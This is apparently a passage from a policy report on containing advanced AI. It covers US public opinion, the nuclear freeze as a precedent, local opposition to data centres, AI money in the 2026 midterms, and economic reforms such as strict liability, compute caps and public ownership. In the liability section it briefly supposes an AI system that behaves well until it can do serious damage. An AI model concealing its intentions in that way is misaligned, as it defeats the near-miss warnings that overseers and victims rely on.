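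The campaign got through the first four stages quickly. More than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed a freeze in March 1982, and in June up to a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn, voters supported a freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 but passed a weakened version by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The Senate then voted it down. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

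The nuclear freeze campaign never got its freeze, but it may have influenced policy in other ways. Congress limited a new long-range missile, the MX, to 50 launchers when Reagan had wanted 100. Reagan also opened talks on long-range weapons in 1982 and became much more conciliatory in public. In 1981, after huge demonstrations in Western Europe, he had proposed that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles. Many observers thought he made the offer because he expected the Soviet Union to refuse. Gorbachev later accepted it, and it became the basis of the 1987 treaty.

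Historians disagree about how much of this to credit to the movement, since the treaty also depended on a change of Soviet leader. The campaign suggests that a government can respond to a movement while rejecting its central demand. Such a response can also weaken the movement. Once talks had begun, many supporters felt less need to march.

### What Americans think about AI

Americans have wanted more regulation of AI for some time. In 2025, Gallup found that 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Views on the pace of AI have hardly changed since. In February 2026, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% said "too slowly" (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). In October, 64% told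 AP-NORC that AI was developing "too fast", and about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Associated Press, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked the question closest to containment, whether the government had done too much, too little or "about the right amount to regulate artificial intelligence (AI)". In June and July, 68% said too little and 8% too much. Even among Republicans, 58% said too little. When CBS News (2026) asked in May how AI would affect "the number of jobs available in the U.S.", 65% expected a decrease and 18% an increase.

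AI is a much lower priority for voters than the economy. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI "very important" to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, just behind gun policy. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports a similar gap. About four in ten voters want Congress to give high priority to new AI laws, compared with eight in ten for living costs.

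Many people also doubt that voting would help. About four in ten trust neither party on AI, according to the Associated Press. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lack confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate it. A voter who expects nothing from either party on AI has little reason to choose between them on that issue.

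### Employees, campaigners and unions

Legislators cannot easily dismiss the AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter as ignorant or hostile to technology. The letter was easy to sign because it asked only for the tools for a slowdown, but for the same reason it was easy to welcome without doing anything that would cost a company money.

Employees have more influence when they can threaten to leave. In 2018 thousands of Google staff objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that in 2026 pressure from OpenAI's staff helped persuade its president, Greg Brockman, to withhold a planned $25 million from a political group that opposes strict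 AI rules.

Campaigners outside the companies ask for more. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Few of them have joined street protests. A PauseAI demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 drew about 60 people, far fewer than the Freeze crowd that filled Central Park.

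Another group, ControlAI, lobbies politicians directly. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. But the campaign then stalled, and the government had still not introduced a bill by the following autumn.

Unions have won binding limits on AI through contracts rather than laws. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the agreement that followed, studios cannot treat AI output as a writer's work or require writers to use AI. Actors struck for 118 days that year and won a right to consent to digital copies of themselves. The strikes worked because the studios could not make films without writers and actors. The strikes changed how a few employers use AI, but screenwriters have no comparable leverage over a laboratory training a model.

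### Opposition to data centres

Local campaigns against data centres have had far more visible success. Residents complain about electricity prices, water, noise and the loss of farmland, and they can take these complaints to a council whose approval the project needs. The whole process, from public opinion to an enacted decision, can take place within one county.

Several organisations count the results, and their figures differ widely. Fortune (2026) gives the 2025 total from Data Center Watch, a project that tracks political risks to the industry. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers the first three months of 2026. For the third quarter, Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports a count by the tracker Relae, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives an estimate of the investment involved. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260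 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a much higher estimate.

| Period | Reported by | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Fortune | Blocked or stalled by local opposition | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed by local opposition | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Johnson | Stopped | 16 | Not given |
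| July to September 2026 | McLaren | Halted | Not given | $64 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Heatmap News | Cancelled after local opposition | Not given | About $130 billion |

The rows do not form a series, because a delayed project may still open. Heatmap News thinks its own figures are too low, since only about 60% of projects disclose their planned cost. But early proposals are the most likely to fail, and developers may never have had the money to build some of them. Some setbacks also have causes other than protest. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) cites an energy research firm that expected 30 to 50% of the year's planned openings to be delayed, partly because of limited power and shortages of grid equipment.

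Even so, opposition to data centres has grown quickly. About half of the projects that met local resistance in 2026 were cancelled, according to Heatmap News, and roughly $1 trillion of planned investment now faces such resistance. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites an August poll in which 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home. A year earlier, they had been about evenly split.

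State governments have started to respond. Legislators in 14 states proposed data center moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one, Data Center Watch reports. Texas and New York later used moratoriums to halt some projects. Some governments now pass restrictions before any developer has applied to build, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026*. Developers have begun to sue local authorities in return, and one Texas county withdrew its ban after a lawsuit, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*.

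The campaigns against data centres are some evidence against the theory that governments must keep investors content, since councils have turned away billions of dollars during an investment boom. But data centres may be easier to refuse than other investments, because they employ few people for their size once built. A council that refuses one gives up tax revenue but few permanent jobs.

### The elections of November 2026

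Two networks of political committees fought over AI in the congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that would replace state laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) lists Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among Leading the Future's donors. Public First supports stricter rules, and half the donations to its main committee came from Anthropic. Both sides therefore drew much of their money from the AI industry.

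| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, according to Scripps News | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the elections, according to NDTV Profit | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own account |
| Supported candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that the group lost most of its riskier bets. The two networks also put most of their money into primaries, where parties choose their candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis in The Intercept that puts their primary spending at $50.7 million. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had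 gone to closely fought general elections.

The race that centred most clearly on AI was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act, and he lost. Public First had spent $15 million to support him, so his defeat is a weaker warning to other legislators than it seems. After the race, Brockman cancelled his second donation, and another of the network's large donors distanced himself from the network. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had also written state AI bills, both won seats in the House with Public First's help.

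In November, Democrats used data centres against Republicans in several important races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Gina Hinojosa, who became governor-elect of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, built on voters' unease about data centres. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, Republican Senator Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who campaigned for phone-free schools and better protection of children online. Leading the Future and a closely linked committee had spent $4.8 million to help Graham, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. On the same day, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

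The 2026 election results do not clearly show that people were voting for AI regulation. More than half of voters told exit pollsters that data centres had been a major factor in their decision, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But voters can name many major factors, and the Democrats did well almost everywhere, including in races where AI hardly came up. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so the issue was not important enough to change their vote.

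The elections may matter more for what politicians now believe. Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million on ads supporting him. Politicians who think being close to AI companies loses votes will keep some distance from them, whether or not they are right. Turning this caution into federal law is harder. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", and the president could still veto it.

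### Do the opponents of AI want the same thing?

People oppose AI for very different reasons. In the Annenberg surveys, 69% expected AI to harm privacy, 61% children's safety online and 58% jobs. Others worry about their power bills, and some fear for human survival. These groups can all vote against the same candidate, but a law that satisfies one group may do nothing for another.

Companies and governments can divide people who oppose AI for different reasons by meeting only some of their demands. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay enough for electricity to keep its data centres from raising residents' bills. Keeping that promise would satisfy residents who cared only about their bills, but it would not make any model safer. Legislators can similarly ban a harmful chatbot for teenagers and tell voters that they have regulated AI. Both measures are worthwhile, but neither gives anyone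 the power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

The Annenberg surveys suggest that this danger is real. Between the spring and the summer, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country did not rise. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from objections to the buildings rather than new fears about the technology. The two attitudes are still related, as CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good are more likely to oppose a data centre.

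Supporters of a broad coalition reply that successful movements have often started out this mixed. The Tory landowners who helped pass the Ten Hours Act were partly taking revenge on manufacturers. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, some because of smog and others because of oil spills, pesticides or dirty rivers. The car workers' union supported the event, although cleaner air would mean costly changes for its members' employers. Congress passed the Clean Air Act by the end of that year.

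These coalitions succeeded because a single measure gave several groups something they wanted. A shorter working day helped workers and appealed to landowners because it hurt their rivals. An equivalent for AI might be an outside audit that tests models for dangers to children and for cyberattack risks, with a regulator who can block any model that fails either test. Parents and people who fear extinction could both campaign for that. It would be harder to build a coalition around a permanent ban on superintelligence, because a ban offers little to people who are mainly worried about their electricity bills.

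### Does blocking a data centre reduce the danger?

Even a successful local campaign may only move a data centre elsewhere, because a developer who loses in one county can try another county, state or country, possibly one with weaker AI laws. In the case Fortune describes, construction of a data centre began a few weeks after residents voted against it. The largest technology companies still expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, according to Heatmap News.

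A real shortage of computing power might not slow frontier AI much either. Suppose a company plans 100 units of capacity, 20 for training its most advanced models and 80 for serving customers, and local opposition blocks 15 of those units. The company can take all 15 from the customers' share and still train its next model on schedule. Customers would be affected first, though the lost revenue could eventually reduce spending on training.

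Delay by itself also does less for safety than a deliberate pause. OpenAI used its September pause to look for weaknesses in its own systems, but a cancelled data centre gives nobody at the company a reason to do that.

Those are good objections to treating local opposition as a form of containment, but they are weaker objections to the movement itself. Developers find it harder to move a project as more places refuse, and Data Center Watch already counts active opposition groups in 49 states. More importantly, many people first learn at a county meeting that an AI company can lose. They also learn how to read a planning application, form an organisation and put pressure on a politician, and they can use those skills to pursue other demands. State legislators could even connect opposition to data centres with the containment of AI by allowing permits only for companies that submit their models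 to outside audits.

Nobody has yet made that connection at scale, and opponents of data centres may stop campaigning once construction is blocked. The Freeze won local victories across the country and had a simpler demand than any AI campaign has found, but its supporters drifted away after the government began talks. Workers may have a more lasting reason to stay involved, because neither audits nor cancelled data centres will replace the wages of people who lose their jobs to AI. About eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise protecting the workforce from AI.

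## Which economic reforms are proposed, and could they come in time?

Replacing lost wages would take economic reform, and the proposals for AI range from a change in the law of damages to public ownership of the leading laboratories. Some would restrain AI companies, while others would let them build what they like and give the public a larger share of the money.

### Making developers pay for harm

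A change in liability law would disturb the present economy least, because companies would keep their owners, prices and profits. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that American law is too lenient on AI developers. A victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer skipped an established precaution that would have prevented the injury. Courts ask whether the developer ran the standard tests, but seldom whether it should have released the system at all. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI, as they do to keeping tigers or blasting rock with dynamite, so that developers would have to pay for the harm even if they were careful.

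Ordinary damages still fail to deter companies from risking the largest disasters. In the earlier example, a company with $50 billion to lose could earn $100 million from a release that had a one in a thousand chance of causing $200 billion of damage, and ordinary damages did not deter it. Weil would make up the difference by charging companies extra for near misses, small accidents that could easily have become catastrophes.

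Suppose near misses are ten times as common as the catastrophe, so the release has a one in a hundred chance of causing a near miss. The company would leave $150 billion of the damage from a catastrophe unpaid. Since the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand, the expected shortfall is $150 million. A court could make up that shortfall by awarding $15 billion in punitive damages for each near miss. The company could afford to pay this, and its expected bill would rise from $50 million to $200 million, twice what it would earn.

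The method works only if there are enough near misses. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but with ten they can cover only ten times that sum. If the largest insurable sum is $50 billion, the limits are $50 trillion and $500 billion. An AI system that behaved well until it could do serious damage might cause no near misses beforehand. In an online discussion, Weil also conceded that companies might learn to eliminate near misses without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. He would therefore allow punitive damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also reduce the larger danger.

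Courts could adopt strict liability without a new law, once a suitable case reached them. State legislators could act sooner, and so could voters in states that allow ballot initiatives, such as California. A company that expected to pay more in damages than it would earn would have a reason to wait, although liability would not give anyone the power to order it to stop. Liability would have little effect on AI run by governments, because governments are largely immune from lawsuits and officials care more about politics than about costs.

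Other legal scholars think lawsuits should only fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), because he thinks liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. Liability also makes use of what developers know about their own systems, and it does not require legislators to agree in advance on how large the risk is. This last advantage is limited, because a court that sets punitive damages for a near miss has to estimate how likely a catastrophe was, and experts disagree about that.

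### Taxes, competition law and company directors

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier propose broader reforms in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. In their example, an AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues. The same software could lead to either result, so they propose changing the incentives. AI companies would pay for the energy they use and the environmental damage they do, pay more tax, and face stricter antitrust enforcement. Company directors would owe duties to more people than the majority shareholders.

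Congress would have to pass the taxes, while the competition agencies and the courts could enforce existing antitrust law. State law largely governs directors' duties. Sanders and Schneier call for "structural change", but these measures would leave private ownership, elections and national sovereignty in place.

They say they want to steer AI towards public benefit, rather than contain it by trying to "slow its pace of improvement or scale of deployment". They criticise pauses, bans on data centres and government screening of frontier models, arguing that these measures treat a social problem as a technical one. O'Neill and colleagues also blame the economic system, but they want firm limits on AI. People who agree that the economy has to change could therefore vote differently on a pause.

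Stricter antitrust enforcement could work against containment. It might reduce the companies' political influence, but in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, more competitors usually mean more danger. It would also make it harder for companies to agree on a slower pace, which is why Amodei wants legal protection for such agreements. Senator Josh Hawley answered "no, no, no" to proposals of that kind, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

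Giving directors wider duties would help only if someone outside the company could enforce them. Anthropic and OpenAI are already public benefit corporations, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors who neglect the public's interests.

Taxes on profits would mainly share the gains. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a levy on AI companies to support workers who lose their jobs. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic voluntarily promised 5% of its shares to such a fund. The stake was worth about $65 billion at Anthropic's late-November valuation, and the fund could receive another 2% each time the company's value rose by half. This is generous, but because the fund would grow richer as Anthropic grew, it would have no financial incentive to support a slowdown.

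### Publicly built models

Governments can also build AI themselves. Sanders and Schneier's best example is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025. They praise its developers for using properly licensed data, existing public computers and hydropower, and for having no profit motive.

Apertus is much smaller than the leading commercial models. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, or about 6 × 10²⁴ in total. That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for the most advanced models.

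Any government with a supercomputer and enough researchers could do the same without a new law. But a public model doesn't restrain private ones, and because anyone can download Apertus, its developers could not recall it if it proved dangerous. Public models help containment indirectly, because a hospital that can fall back on one can more easily switch off a commercial model, and officials who have built one can better judge what companies tell them.

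Mariana Mazzucato and Fausto Gernone, writing for Project Syndicate in 2024, want governments to shape markets by attaching conditions to public money. Companies that receive it would have to share their profits, meet labour and environmental standards and be more open about their technology. Mazzucato and Gernone compare the internet, which a US defence agency helped design as a neutral network on which anyone could build, with the telephone, which private monopolies developed. One of these, AT&T, persuaded the regulator in 1955 to ban another company's device for reducing noise on the line.

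A government could add outside safety tests to those conditions. This would affect small companies more than Google, which doesn't need a grant, though even Google wants public contracts and building permits. The comparison with the internet is also awkward for containment, because openness helped the internet spread and would help a dangerous model spread too.

### A commons with limits

O'Neill and colleagues argue that growth itself drives the danger, and they want countries to govern AI as a global commons, a resource that its users manage together. They draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that farmers, fishers and herders often looked after shared water, fish and pasture without private owners or central control. The successful groups agreed on who could use the resource, watched one another and punished offenders.

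Frontier AI has few enough developers for them to monitor one another. But most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no part in developing the system, unlike herders who overgraze a pasture and soon run short of grass themselves. The public would therefore need to take part in any mutual monitoring arrangement, and O'Neill and colleagues recommend citizens' assemblies and other forms of direct participation.

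Their most practical proposal is a cap on resources, such as a limit on the energy a data centre may use or a "compute budget" for AI. They also suggest high taxes on energy-hungry uses, so that companies would run them only where the benefit was large. A cap is more reliable than a tax or an efficiency target because it also stops the rebound effect that worried Pueyo.

A cap on training would slow AI considerably but not stop it. O'Neill and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, which is at least four doublings every two years. Better methods add the equivalent of about three more, if the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months. A fixed cap on computing power would end the growth from larger training runs, but better methods would still make the permitted computing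 power eight times as effective after two years. To hold capability steady, a government would have to cut the cap by seven eighths every two years.

One national government could impose such a cap, but a global commons would need a treaty. Part of the idea already has political support in the United States, where Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a halt to all construction of AI data centres, to "give democracy a chance to catch up" (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*).

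Other parts of the post-growth programme would change what companies build and who owns them. O'Neill and colleagues prefer AI tools for specific problems to agents that act on their own, much as Suleyman does. They would design systems to perform adequately on several goals instead of maximising one. They would also turn the main laboratories into collectively owned non-profits. OpenAI's history suggests that these non-profits would need steady public funding to pay for computing.

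O'Neill and colleagues favour a job guarantee for workers over a basic income. The gains from AI would pay for useful jobs that the market undervalues, such as mental health support, so people would keep a sense of purpose as well as an income. The guarantee would share the benefits of AI without limiting the technology.

### Public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would give the public a 50% stake in every large American AI company. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. A public fund would hold the shares and could not sell them. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares.

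Unlike Nathan Sanders and Schneier, Senator Bernie Sanders wants the power to stop AI development. In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he says Americans must be able to "slow it down". Half the votes would be enough to block any shareholder resolution. But shareholders rarely vote on whether to train or release a model, so the fund's commissioners would also need allies on the company's board.

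The payments could make the public reluctant to use its power. The senator's office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is about $1,030 for each American. If the commissioners delayed a model and the companies lost a fifth of their value, the payment would fall by about $200. Voters would then have a financial reason to oppose the delay, just as Block's officials have a reason to protect investment. The estimate is also optimistic, because the fund could raise the $350 billion only from dividends. Since it would own half of each company, the companies, many of which make no profit, would have to pay out $700 billion a year in all.

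TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave the bill virtually no chance of passing and noted that Norway's oil fund, which Sanders admires, limits itself to 10% of any company. Smaller stakes have attracted wider interest. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers a proposal from the company itself, and Trump has spoken of making the American public "a partner". A 5% stake would give the government some of the profit, hardly any control, and another reason to want the company to grow.

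O'Neill and colleagues also see a strong case for nationalising AI development, or for moving it to an international laboratory like CERN, the particle physics centre that European governments founded in 1954. Congress could nationalise American companies, but would probably have to pay their shareholders enormous compensation. Creating an international laboratory would require several governments to cooperate.

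A single public project would go furthest towards containment, because it could stop work without losing customers to a competitor. But governments would also have to close the private laboratories, or the project would just add another team to the race. A country that did this alone would still face rival countries, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can behave very badly even without commercial pressure.

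| Proposal | Who could enact it | Effect on the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Courts, state legislatures, voters in some states, Congress | Makes dangerous releases unprofitable, if near misses are common enough |
| Taxes on AI profits | Congress | Shares the gains |
| Stricter antitrust | Competition agencies and courts | Weakens large companies but hinders agreements to slow down |
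| Wider duties for directors | Mostly state legislatures | Little, unless outsiders can sue |
| Public models | Any government with a supercomputer | None directly; reduces dependence on companies |
| Caps on computing | National governments, or a treaty | Slows the most capable models |
| Public stake of 50% | Congress | Shares the gains; could slow development if voters accept smaller payments |
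| Single public project | Congress, or several governments together | Could stop development, if private laboratories close |

### How long did earlier changes of doctrine take?

Most of these reforms would need a majority to believe that governments should intervene more in markets. Earlier economic doctrines took a long time to win majority support.

John Maynard Keynes argued that a government should borrow and spend during a slump, because private firms will not invest when nobody is buying. In 1929 he and Hubert Henderson wrote a pamphlet supporting the British Liberal Party's promise of large public works, but the Liberals came third in the election. He published his full theory in 1936. The Treasury first used his methods in the wartime budget of 1941, and in 1944 the government accepted responsibility for keeping employment high.

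Neoliberals waited longer. In 1947, Hayek gathered a few dozen economists, historians and journalists at a Swiss resort, where they founded the Mont Pelerin Society. For decades its members wrote books, trained students and helped set up think tanks, while most governments followed Keynes.

| | Keynesian economics | Neoliberalism |
|---|---|---|
| First organised advocates | 1929, the Liberal campaign in Britain | 1947, the Mont Pelerin Society |
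| First use by a government | 1941, the British budget | 1975, Chile's military government |
| Policy in the United States | 1946, the Employment Act | 1981, Reagan's presidency |
| Years from advocates to policy | 12 to 17 | 28 to 34 |

The choice of dates affects the result. Sweden's government was already borrowing to pay for public works in 1933, and some of the neoliberals had first met in Paris in 1938. Two doctrines are too few to show how long adoption normally takes. But neither went from organised advocacy to national policy within ten years in Britain or the United States. Supporters of post-growth economics held their first international conference in Paris in 2008, and no large economy has adopted their programme since.

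Forecasts for advanced AI range from a few years to several decades. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, for the arrival of the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. Respondents to the 2023 survey of computer scientists gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Amodei's September 2026 warning about AI agents and the internet concerned the following 6 to 12 months. Nathan Sanders and Schneier think AI will take years, if not decades, to become part of ordinary business and government.

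If a campaign for a new economic doctrine began in 2026 and moved as fast as the Keynesians did, it would reach government between 2038 and 2043, too late for the Metaculus date but in time for 2047. At the neoliberals' speed, it would arrive between 2054 and 2060, after both dates. The forecasts measure different things, and one of them shifted by 30 years within six years, so it could easily shift again. Still, AI may develop quickly, and a containment plan that works only if it develops slowly would offer little protection in that case.

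### Can economic change come faster?

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi gave a reason to think that reform need not wait for a new doctrine. He argued that as markets spread in the nineteenth century, they treated labour and land as ordinary goods, and that this provoked a countermovement of workers, landowners and even business people who wanted protection from the damage. Britain, France, Germany and Austria had very different governments, yet they passed similar laws on factories and public health. Many of the sponsors firmly opposed socialism. Polanyi concluded that this protection had mostly arisen without a plan, unlike the free market, which politicians had deliberately created.

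The politics of 2026 fits this account quite well. Conservatives such as Thayer and Hawley want to hold AI companies accountable without rejecting capitalism. But Polanyi's countermovement responded to damage people could already see, and it took decades. Polanyi also blamed the unresolved conflict between markets and protection for the rise of fascism, so a society may protect itself in ways few supporters of containment would want.

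Others argue that crises speed up change. The economist Milton Friedman, a founding member of the Mont Pelerin Society, wrote in 1982 that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that people then turn to "the ideas that are lying around". The Depression and the war led people to Keynes's ideas, and the inflation of the 1970s led them to Friedman's. On this view, most of the 12 to 34 years went into preparation, and the change itself was quick. Supporters of AI reform could shorten the wait by preparing bills and regulators' procedures before the next accident.

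Crises don't always change economic policy much, though. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments rescued the banks and tightened some rules, but within a few years many were cutting public spending again. An AI accident large enough to discredit an economic doctrine might also be too large to recover from.

A government can also depart from its economic doctrine without much of a crisis or a campaign. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* quotes an analyst at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, who calls these purchases "one of the most monumental changes in U.S. economic policy". The administration made them in less than two years. But Congress approved none of them, so a later president could sell the stakes just as quickly, and the administration did not buy them to make anything safer.

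In *Strategy for Labor* (1964), the French social theorist André Gorz proposed combining immediate reform with deeper change through "non-reformist reforms". Unlike reforms that leave power where it is, people can win these now and gain more power to win the next one. His example was a housing programme. Paying private developers to build on private land gives families homes but strengthens the developers, while having public bodies build on public land provides the same homes and also gives the public control over where and how cities grow.

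Ranking proposals by Gorz's test gives a different order from ranking them by how radical they are. A public AI fund could pay out large sums and still leave every decision with the companies. A modest rule giving outsiders access to a company's test results might do more, because those outsiders would know what to ask for next.

### Liability as a first step

Strict liability passes Gorz's test better than most of the proposals, since it gives the victims of an accident a power that doesn't depend on an official's willingness to act. It could lead to a licence for frontier AI in this way:

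1. A state makes developers strictly liable for harm to people outside the transaction.
2. After an accident the victims sue, and the court orders the company to hand over its internal test results.
3. The state requires developers to carry insurance. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities.
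4. Insurers inspect the models before they agree to cover them, as American insurers began to do with steam boilers in the 1860s.
5. Insurers and careful developers, who both lose money when a careless developer has an accident, press for a licence that everybody must obtain.

By the fourth step, a wealthy industry would have its own reasons to want safer AI. This would partly answer Lindblom and Block's argument, because some private investors would then gain from the limits.

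The process could easily stall at the start. California's governor vetoed a bill on AI safety and liability in 2024. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft in October 2026 that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, but victims would still have to show that a developer had failed to take reasonable precautions. National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a stricter bill that would make chatbot providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. That bill covers injuries to users, who are not the likely victims of a catastrophe, and by November it had passed only one committee.

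Congress could also block the states. In 2005 it protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October that would override some state AI laws. Any such law would need a clear exception for damages claims.

Insurance is another weak point. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, but not catastrophes. The article favours strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, with a limit on what developers owe. Congress set such a limit for nuclear power in 1957, when insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Weil objects that a limit helps compensate victims but removes the reason to prevent the largest disasters.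 Companies offered a choice between a limit and a licence would probably campaign for the limit.

Tobacco shows that lawsuits can lead to regulation, but that this can take a long time. American smokers began suing cigarette makers in 1954, and for about forty years the companies paid no damages. From 1994, state governments sued to recover the cost of treating smokers. Minnesota's case made millions of pages of internal documents public, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco products in 2009, 15 years after the first state lawsuit. If AI followed the same timetable from a first successful lawsuit in 2027, a regulator would get its powers in 2042.
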